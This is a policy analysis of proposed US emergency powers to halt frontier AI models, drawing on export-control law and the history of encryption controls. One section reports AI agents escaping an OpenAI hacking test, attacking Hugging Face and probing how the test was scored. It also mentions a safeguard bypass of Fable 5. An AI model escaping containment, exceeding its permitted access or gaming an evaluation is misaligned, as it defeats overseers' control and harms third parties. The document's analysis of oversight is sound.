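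A company would also wait a long time for court review. It has 10 days to request a hearing within Commerce, which then has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this process they could have ended before a court reviewed them.

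The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, although Congress would get a copy within three days. The company would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because the order would have to describe the dangerous conduct and any possible fix, give a timeline for compliance and set out the criteria for lifting the restrictions.

Anthropic's draft involves a judge from the start. Courts can act quickly when necessary. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. Anthropic has itself had help from a judge in a dispute with the government, winning a preliminary victory in its court fight with the Pentagon in March 2026, according to Faegre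 Drinker.

Handling secret evidence is a harder problem. If the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign group plans to use a model in an attack, it will not want to show the message to the developer. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but if the company's lawyers lack the clearances to see it, the judge will hear only the government's side of a technical question that the company understands best. The FRONTIER Act instead requires Commerce, at a hearing, to give the company "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the emergency section makes no exception for secret information. Officials might leave their best evidence out of the case to avoid disclosing it.

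Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance each day that someone will use a model in an attack that does $1 billion in damage. Waiting two days for a judge has an expected cost of about $20 million (2 × 0.01 × $1 billion). Now suppose the alarm is false and the shutdown costs the company and its customers $10 million a day. The mistake costs $70 million if a judge ends the shutdown after a week, and $450 million if it lasts 45 days. On these invented figures, officials should be able to shut down a model before they see a judge, but they should not be able to keep it shut down for 45 days without a judge's review.

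In an emergency, American surveillance law lets the Attorney General authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent at once, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. An AI statute could likewise let the Commerce Secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge's approval within a week. A week may be too short to test a model properly, since Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks in June. But the judge would only have to decide whether the evidence justified keeping the model offline while the tests continued.

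### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic would gain from having a judge involved. It was the target of the June order, and any emergency law would apply to it. Newsquawk reported that the company also objected in the Senate talks to giving Commerce "an ongoing injunction power". But on 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic wrote that when a model poses catastrophic risks, "the government should have the legal authority to block or deter its deployment".

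David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerates dangers to get rules that hurt its competitors. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, made a similar accusation that year and said the rules would hurt developers who publish their models. The charge is more plausible for costly audits and reports than for this part of the draft, because a judge would protect OpenAI or a small start-up from a mistaken order as much as they would protect Anthropic.

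A better criticism is that the government could rarely use the power, because the draft combines a high threshold, a short list of dangers and a single route to court. The draft would also bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. If Commerce were slow, or if the Secretary were friendly with the company, the NSA could only complain.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a related objection to the FRONTIER Act. It credits the bill with letting the government halt a model, but worries that developers with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems" would still make the first decision. Developers would also make that decision under Anthropic's draft, and the government would have to win in court to reverse it.

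### Temporary denial orders in export enforcement

The Commerce Department can already stop a company from exporting before hearing its objections. Under section 766.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, it can issue a temporary denial order, which takes away some or all of the company's right to export. Other companies, including its suppliers and shippers, generally may not export to it or help it export.

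BIS investigators apply to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for an order, usually without telling the company. They must show that the order is necessary in the public interest "to prevent an imminent violation". The regulation defines "imminent" more carefully than the FRONTIER Act does. A violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so investigators do not need to know when it will happen. They can point to an earlier violation that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to happen again. A careless paperwork mistake would not normally be enough.

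In June 2022, for example, BIS used the power against Quicksilver Manufacturing and two related companies in North Carolina. It alleged that they had sent customers' technical drawings for satellite, rocket and defence prototypes to China for 3D printing without the necessary licences. The companies had to stop exporting at once, and anyone could read the allegations because BIS publishes its denial orders.

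An order lasts up to 180 days. To renew it, BIS must ask at least 20 days before it expires and explain why the danger continues. The company can object in writing up to seven days before the order expires. Each renewal also normally lasts up to 180 days, but since 2023 BIS has been able to get a full year if it shows a pattern of repeated or continuing violations.

A company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the government. The judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary in charge of BIS has five more to accept, change or reject it. The order stays in force during the appeal. The company gets an answer in about three weeks, compared with up to 40 days for a hearing under the FRONTIER Act. However, the head of the bureau that asked for the order makes the final decision.

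Repeated renewals could turn an emergency restriction on an AI model into a long-term one. BIS issued a temporary denial order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in March 2008 and kept renewing it for more than 15 years. Each renewal may have been justified, because the airline kept obtaining American aircraft and parts, but in practice the order was not temporary. The FRONTIER Act, like the export regulation, requires a new finding for each renewal but doesn't limit the number of renewals. Congress could require a judge to approve any renewal that would keep a model restricted for more than six months. By then, Commerce should have test results to show the judge.

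The FRONTIER Act also requires the Secretary to lift an order once the company meets the criteria written into it or the risk is no longer imminent. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for lifting them. A company has only 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the department does not answer within five days. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but even if it has fixed the fault, the bill gives it no right to restart the model.

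### The Fable 5 bypass under each test

On the public evidence, the bypass would not have met the FRONTIER Act's test for a final order. Anthropic's comparisons suggested that it added little to what other models could already do, so it is hard to see how the bypass could have led to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary would probably also have had to rely on the first listed cause, help with a weapon. The second applies only to a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal who tells Fable 5 what to do at each step is overseeing it. Commerce would therefore have had to show that the model's answers amounted to help with a cyber weapon and that people could not easily get the same help elsewhere.

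A provisional order is more likely, because it would have required only a preliminary determination and officials did not know on 12 June how much the bypass unlocked. But they would have struggled to explain why they had no time to give notice, since they had spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Under the bill, those talks could have become a formal chance to fix the problem, with a written description of it.

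Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to go to court on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic did not publish its comparisons with other models until the end of the month, so the judge would have had to rely on Amazon's findings, officials' concerns and Anthropic's insistence that the danger was small. A cautious judge might have granted a short-term order, though probably a narrower one than a licence requirement for all foreigners. A judge's review would have been more useful a week later, after security specialists had read the findings and Anthropic's engineers had met the government's.

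The Kill Switch Act would not have applied, because nobody had reported an incident. The Senate draft might not have applied either, since a power to block a release may not cover a model that, like Fable 5, had already been on sale for three days. A temporary denial order would not have worked, because Commerce had not accused Anthropic of breaking an export rule.

Neither Amazon nor the government has published its evidence, so the public cannot tell how much the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, as Fox Business reported, even a final order might have been lawful.

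The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June letter, which cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason to avoid the bill's deadlines and hearings. The bill's limit on officials covers actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could question whether the stated reason was the real one, but the company would have to sue and prove what officials were really worried about.

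### The Hugging Face breach and internal use

The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that around 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

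The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. No official could have ordered the model stopped in the first nine days, because nobody in government or at OpenAI knew whose model it was.

At least one of the models involved was unreleased. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned the Treasury Secretary in a letter about an "undisclosed models loophole", a term from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The loophole often covers AI companies' best models, because only their own staff can use them. Banks asked how a new oversight body could deal with such models and how hard it would be for China to steal them.

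The FRONTIER Act is the only proposal that clearly covers this case. It would let Commerce restrict "development, deployment, or internal use". The agents' conduct matches two of the listed causes, since they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control. But Commerce would have to find a present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage. No public account of the breach describes harm close to that. The risk could still have been that high if the agents were able to reach a hospital or a power company as easily, or if OpenAI was still running them without better containment on 20 July. There is not enough public information to judge either point.

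The Kill Switch Act might not cover the breach. The bill would treat agents pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not intend as a loss of control, even if they did no damage. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's network. A court might accept this, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good counterargument.

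The bill has a second gap. It covers a company that offers "such technology" to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI easily earns that much from its other models, but it could not have earned anything from a model it had never released. If "such technology" refers to each model separately, the bill does not cover unreleased models.

These gaps look accidental. The bill's text is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind. They could fix the first gap by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their controlled environment, and the second by counting a company's revenue from all its AI models.

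The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would have let the government block a later release of the model but not stop OpenAI from running it in July. Baker Botts summarizes Anthropic's draft as covering a model's "release or use." That phrase may include a company's own use, but only the bill's text could confirm that.

Officials also need to know what a company is doing before they can restrict its internal use of a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers would have to report incidents such as a loss of control, and large ones would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In this case, the deadline would have been 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. A much shorter deadline, perhaps 24 hours when a model has reached someone else's network, would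 be more useful, even if the first report contained mistakes.

Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when they use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. Officials would learn more about the most important kind of internal use.

Officials would also have to check that a company had obeyed an order. Customers notice within minutes when a company withdraws a public model, but outsiders cannot see whether engineers are still running a model in a private data centre. The Kill Switch Act has Homeland Security verify compliance through audits, usage data and inspections. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no such provision. For the largest developers, Commerce could ask the outside organisation that already assesses the company to check,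 but for smaller ones it might need a court order or an employee willing to talk.

An order against internal use could stop the people trying to fix the problem. After the July breach, OpenAI's engineers may have needed to run the same agents again to learn how they escaped. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict some uses without banning all of them, so an order could ban the agents from any internet-connected machine and still allow tests on isolated computers. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to preserve the model's weights and usage records, which investigators would need for those tests.

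## Limiting foreign access, and what encryption controls showed

The emergency bills would cut off access to a model for all its users. The June letter targeted only foreigners, and Congress may want to keep that kind of power, because officials can reasonably want a model to be available to an American hospital but not to a foreign intelligence service. A law limiting foreign access has to specify which foreigners it covers, what they may not receive, and how a company can identify them.

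### Whom to keep out, and from what

A rule that restricts access by country is the easiest to follow. It is also easy to evade, through a server in another country.

A rule can restrict access based on the user's nationality, as Lutnick's June letter did, or based on who owns the customer, as the November 2026 chip rule does. If a rule for AI models were based on ownership, a Chinese citizen working for a German carmaker could keep using the model, but the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company could not. A developer can check a business customer's ownership when they sign the contract. This check does not help with individual accounts, and a spy can get around it by setting up a company with no apparent links to a restricted country.

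A rule can also restrict how a model is used. A developer can enforce such a rule with classifiers that block dangerous requests from anyone, without needing to know who the user is. The June dispute ended with a new classifier. But officials had imposed the order because they doubted the safeguards, and a rule on uses works only as well as its safeguards.

Drafters can combine these tests. The chip rule sets a threshold for data centres and also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or parents if the supplier files monthly reports, according to WilmerHale. It also exempts data centres from the main threshold if they provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content. Suppliers that want to show they did not know of a prohibited use must keep records of how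 a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Drafters also have to decide whether to control only copies of the weights or remote access as well. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled only copies, Commerce would by default refuse licences outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad in facilities built around American chips, The National Law Review reported. The November rule removed that extension too, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rules for weights should probably be stricter than those for remote access, because a developer can close an account but cannot recall a stolen copy.

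| Choice | What it would have changed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block named countries | Very little, since Anthropic already barred users in China |
| Block companies by ownership | Most business customers could have kept access, but individual accounts would have remained a problem |
| Block dangerous uses | Both models could have stayed online with tighter safeguards, if officials had trusted them |
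| Control weights only | No customer would have lost access |
| Exempt allies | Users in countries such as Canada and Britain could have kept access, but so could the South Korean provider that worried officials |
| Exempt vetted partners | Organisations using Mythos 5 for defence could have kept it instead of waiting two weeks or more |
| Exempt foreign employees | Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept working with the models, including on a fix |
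| Require identity checks | With checks already in place, Anthropic could have cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans |

Identity checks also have drawbacks. During the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. Checking every user's passport would create a valuable target for thieves and would not stop people from sharing accounts. A law could instead require checks only for the riskiest functions, such as help with writing exploits.

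Employers must also comply with federal limits on discrimination by citizenship status. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents. A statute that restricts foreign employees should therefore specify what a company may ask them. Restrictions also affect companies other than AI developers. Mondaq reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the June order because its Canadian teams had lost access to the models.

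### Encryption as a munition

The US government has tried before to keep widely useful software from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence from the department to export it. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop American spies from reading foreign communications.

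The controls depended largely on the length of the key. An *n*-bit key can take 2^*n* values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer that tests a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years to try every 56-bit key, and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of ordinary software if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. So Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for most other people. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

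The rules were also awkward to apply to software that people could copy. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could export. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version of PGP page by page to rebuild the program.

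In November 1996, President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules are usually looser and make exceptions for published software and for products already available from foreign sources, but neither exception applied to encryption, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) noted. Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the person took steps to keep foreigners out. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the police obtain a copy of the key.

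Few customers wanted a product that let the American government recover their keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. That September the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed much stronger encryption for insurers, health companies and online merchants in many countries, having already made a similar concession to banks.

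The main relaxation of encryption controls came in a January 2000 rule. It let companies export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after one technical review, and sell retail encryption products to foreign governments too. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after sending the Commerce Department a copy or the web address. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned, and the government still requires some reviews and reports today.

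The old limits weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some run by the American government, still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### Why the government gave way

In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. But foreign availability alone did not change U.S. export policy. Clinton stated in his 1996 order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and his administration kept the controls for three more years. In December 1998 it persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, though several of them had little enthusiasm for enforcing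 the limit.

Industry pressure is probably the best-supported explanation for the timing. By mid-1999, more than 250 of the 435 members of the House had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The White House announced its new policy on 16 September, before the House could vote. Otherwise, the administration might have had to accept a law that left it much less discretion.

The policy had to change eventually because online commerce needed stronger encryption. People would not send credit card numbers over the internet if a student could read them. Banks and online merchants got their exemptions first, which suggests that officials accepted this argument well before they gave up on the rest of the controls. The commercial need also helped the encryption industry's campaign, because many companies that didn't sell encryption were asking for stronger encryption too.

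The evidence for the courts' influence is weaker. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the controls in May 1999, four months before the announcement, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the decision, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to revisit the whole policy. The new rule freed public source code, as the plaintiffs wanted. But the government, which had won similar cases elsewhere, asked the court to reconsider. The litigation may well have shaped the source code provision, but it does not easily explain why companies could suddenly sell finished products abroad, since the court had not addressed those.

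### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four pages. The government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions, which are formulas that turn data into a short code. Bernstein built Snuffle around a hash function to show that the distinction was absurd.

He asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code, a set of instructions in English and a paper on the method. It told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it decided the rules did not cover the paper.

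Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, after Commerce took over the controls. Her 1997 injunction also protected anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She suspended the injunction during the appeal.

A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do things, but the majority answered that this function does not remove First Amendment protection, because otherwise the government could censor spoken commands once computers understood them.

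The licensing system then failed for two reasons. First, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges thought was hardly a limit. Second, Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

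The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. It also did not have to weigh an immediate danger to the country, because the government had not argued that Snuffle posed one. According to Internet Library, one of the two judges in the majority found merit in the dissent's view that source code is often just a tool, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

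According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion after agreeing in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. The rehearing never took place, because the January 2000 rule changed the controls. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work. Lawyers still quote the opinion, but no court has to follow it.

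Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to teach students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter that contained the code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. He lost in the district court, which held that source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges unanimously reversed that decision. They held that source code is protected speech, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But they made restrictions easier to justify than the Ninth Circuit had. They said judges should consider what the code does and apply "intermediate scrutiny", which allows a restriction that serves an important interest if the government can show that the harm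 is real and the restriction would directly reduce it. National security could outweigh the speaker's interest.

The court did not decide whether the encryption controls passed this test. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the new rule, and the case seems to have ended without a decision on that point. *Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

### Papers, weights and hosted models

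The reasoning applies most clearly to published research. Scientists write papers to communicate, and the State Department itself stopped trying to control Bernstein's paper. If Commerce required a licence before a researcher could publish a better way to train a hacking model, it would probably have to prove that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, which is very hard to do for a paper on a general technique.

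Model weights are a harder case. An essay in Lawfare argues that they deserve no such protection, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. On this view, weights are closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on.

EFF opposes export controls on language models, citing the principle from the 1990s that code is speech and arguing that people need access to such tools to express themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued more cautiously to the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor any rules for open models. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine them and repeat experiments, and a court might protect that kind of publication more readily than a sale to a business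 customer.

The Lawfare essay is more persuasive on what weights mostly do, but the government might not need to win that argument. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for copying encrypted DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could treat weights the same way. Commerce would then need good evidence that the particular model was dangerous and that the control would help.

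Design files for guns have raised the same dispute. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts how the State Department ordered Cody Wilson, who had made the first 3D-printed gun, to take his files off the internet. Years of litigation followed without a Supreme Court ruling on whether such files are speech.

When BIS exempted published weights from the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it explained that the benefits of publishing such models "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. It did not say that the Constitution required the exemption. A later administration could decide that the risks of publishing a more dangerous model outweigh the benefits.

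For hosted models, the issue is whether the models' answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are and criticises one of the first judges to consider the question for suggesting that they might not be. If TechFreedom is right, the June order did serious harm, because Americans lost access to lawful information when Anthropic shut the models down.

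The Ninth Circuit held that cutting Bernstein off from foreign readers burdened his own right to speak. A developer could make the same argument against an order that names only foreigners, although it would have to show that its model's answers are in some sense its own speech. Anthropic never went to court over the June order, so no judge considered these questions.

The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 probably helps the government. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. It unanimously upheld the law, relying on evidence that China could collect Americans' data. But that law was much better prepared than the June letter, since Congress had passed it after public debate and given the company months to comply.

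Congress can reduce the risk by including the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. A model restriction would need a specific standard of danger, a fixed time limit and quick access to a judge. If a court decided that access to Fable 5 was speech, an open-ended order like Lutnick's would be hard to defend.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The export regulations already have a test for foreign availability, which is met when a product of comparable quality is available from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Anyone can copy open weights without limit, so foreign open-weight models meet the quantity requirement, and the dispute is about whether their quality is comparable.

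CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, gives many models the same tasks and estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI then finds the American model with the most similar ability and checks how long ago it was released.

CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it a score of 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

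| Chinese model | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2, released in June by Z.ai | CAISI, July | Similar to an American model about six months older overall, and to one about four months older at hacking |
| Kimi K3, released in July by Moonshot AI | British and American government testers, July and August | Well behind at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2; no estimate in months |
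| GLM-5.3, released in August by Z.ai | Epoch AI, reported in November | Six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so its estimate is more reliable.

The figures for GLM-5.2 come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The Kimi K3 results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working exploits. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did with about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed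 the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can break into a small, badly defended network if someone gives it a way in.

Other measures made the gap look smaller that summer. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. But a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks, which matter most for hacking. Kimi K3 also fell from third to ninth on one widely used ranking by September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

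The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, puts the gap at an estimated three to six months in September and suggests that it could reach nine, citing tighter rules on renting chips and American companies' defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, made when the November chip rule was only days old.

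For an attacker, the practical gap is smaller than the measured one. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with them on. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in CAISI's ten trials of exploit development, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### Would cut-offs send users to China?

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that unpredictable restrictions make Chinese models more attractive. According to The National Law Review, President Macron of France raised a similar concern at the G7 summit in June, warning that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers.

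The senators' most striking evidence was that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, according to the letter from Senator Schiff's office. The letter does not name the lab, but the description fits Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. Investors may have been reacting to the new model, which did well in coding tests. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, and its market value had reached $65 billion by mid-July, so the price mainly reflected hopes for the company's future.

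In the letter's one example of actual switching, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July breach because American models refused too many of its requests. This is good evidence that strict safeguards can drive defenders away, but it reveals little about the effect of cut-offs, since the company still had access to the American models. The example also suggests a risk in the June settlement, because Anthropic's new classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

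According to The National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for around 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face. These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but they don't compare use before and after the order. Developers had been moving to cheap, downloadable models well before June, and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most businesses.

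The senators' argument is plausible but so far largely unproven. Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic and the cloud companies know how much each customer spent before 12 June and after 1 July, and Congress could ask them for aggregate figures. If foreign customers came back more slowly than American ones, who lost the same models for the same period, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the damage to foreign trust.

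But even a few months' lead can be valuable. Defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have one as good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies can slow down for safety only as far as their lead allows, so he wants democracies to keep the lead "as large as possible". Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* but doubts that any lead will ever seem large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer.

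Encryption is a weaker precedent for AI controls than it first appears. A foreign programmer could copy a published encryption method and get the same strength, so the American control protected very little. Chinese AI models, by contrast, have remained months behind American ones. If the gap in hacking ability stays between four and eight months, a downloadable model would match Mythos 5's June 2026 hacking ability between October 2026 and February 2027. Kimi K3's results suggest this would happen late in that range or after it. A control can therefore delay foreign access, but it needs an expiry date.

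The choice of whom to restrict also affects how long the lead lasts. In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through distillation. Closing those developers' accounts could help preserve the lead, but banning a French bank does not, and it gives the bank a reason to find another supplier. Just Security has published the broader argument that export controls can delay a rival but no longer decide who leads, because open models and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

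A statute could require Commerce to compare a restricted model with the best downloadable ones every three months and publish the result. If a downloadable model could do the same dangerous things, the restriction on foreigners would end unless officials showed that the American model made those things much easier for an untrained person. CAISI would have to work faster than it usually has. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

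## Appeals, courts and oversight by Congress

Any agency that can restrict a model will sometimes make mistakes. When it does, the company can ask the agency to reconsider, a judge can decide whether the order was lawful, and Congress can demand the records or change the law. Under current export control law, a company has few rights against the agency and courts can do little to help, so checking the agency falls more to Congress than it does in most areas of regulation.

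### The company's case to the agency

In June, Anthropic could not test whether other models had the same weakness until it knew exactly what Amazon's researchers had done. A useful notice would include the prompts, settings and tools the testers used, so the company's engineers could repeat the test the same day. It would also explain why the agency considers the result dangerous and what change would satisfy it.

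If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse an ordinary export licence, it must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to respond. A company that receives an is-informed letter gets no such warning. It can probably appeal to the Under Secretary in charge of BIS within 45 days, but the restriction stays in force unless he suspends it, and the regulations set no fixed deadline for his decision. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic himself, so the company would have been asking one of his subordinates to overrule him. Congress could instead give appeals to a small panel that includes technical experts from other departments.

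The company may have to reveal trade secrets, such as how its safeguards work, to make its case. *Enforcement*, in the U.S. Code's export control provisions, requires Commerce to keep information from licence applications and investigations confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects developers, but it also covers the department's own licence decisions, which gives officials a legal reason not to publish a letter like the one to Anthropic. A law on models could keep the company's technical information confidential and still require the agency to publish the order and its reasons, except anything that would help an attacker.

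Deadlines should bind both sides, and Congress has to decide what happens when the agency misses one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request for reconsideration fails if Homeland Security does not answer it, so officials can keep an order in force by ignoring the request. If the order lapsed instead, officials would have a strong reason to answer, but a dangerous model could then come back online because the agency was short of staff.

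### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

Besides requiring notice and comment, the Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue when an agency's decision harms them, and a judge can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency has to show that it considered the important evidence and had a sensible reason for treating similar cases differently. Under that test, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, which, in Anthropic's comparisons, found the same vulnerabilities.

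ECRA removes most of these protections. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts "functions exercised" under the Act from the general rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions require Commerce to offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking the export rules or the related rules on foreign boycotts. A company that obeyed the June letter therefore had no right to a hearing, although one that defied it would have had a formal hearing before any fine. Defying the letter to get a hearing would have been risky, because a wilful breach is also a crime.

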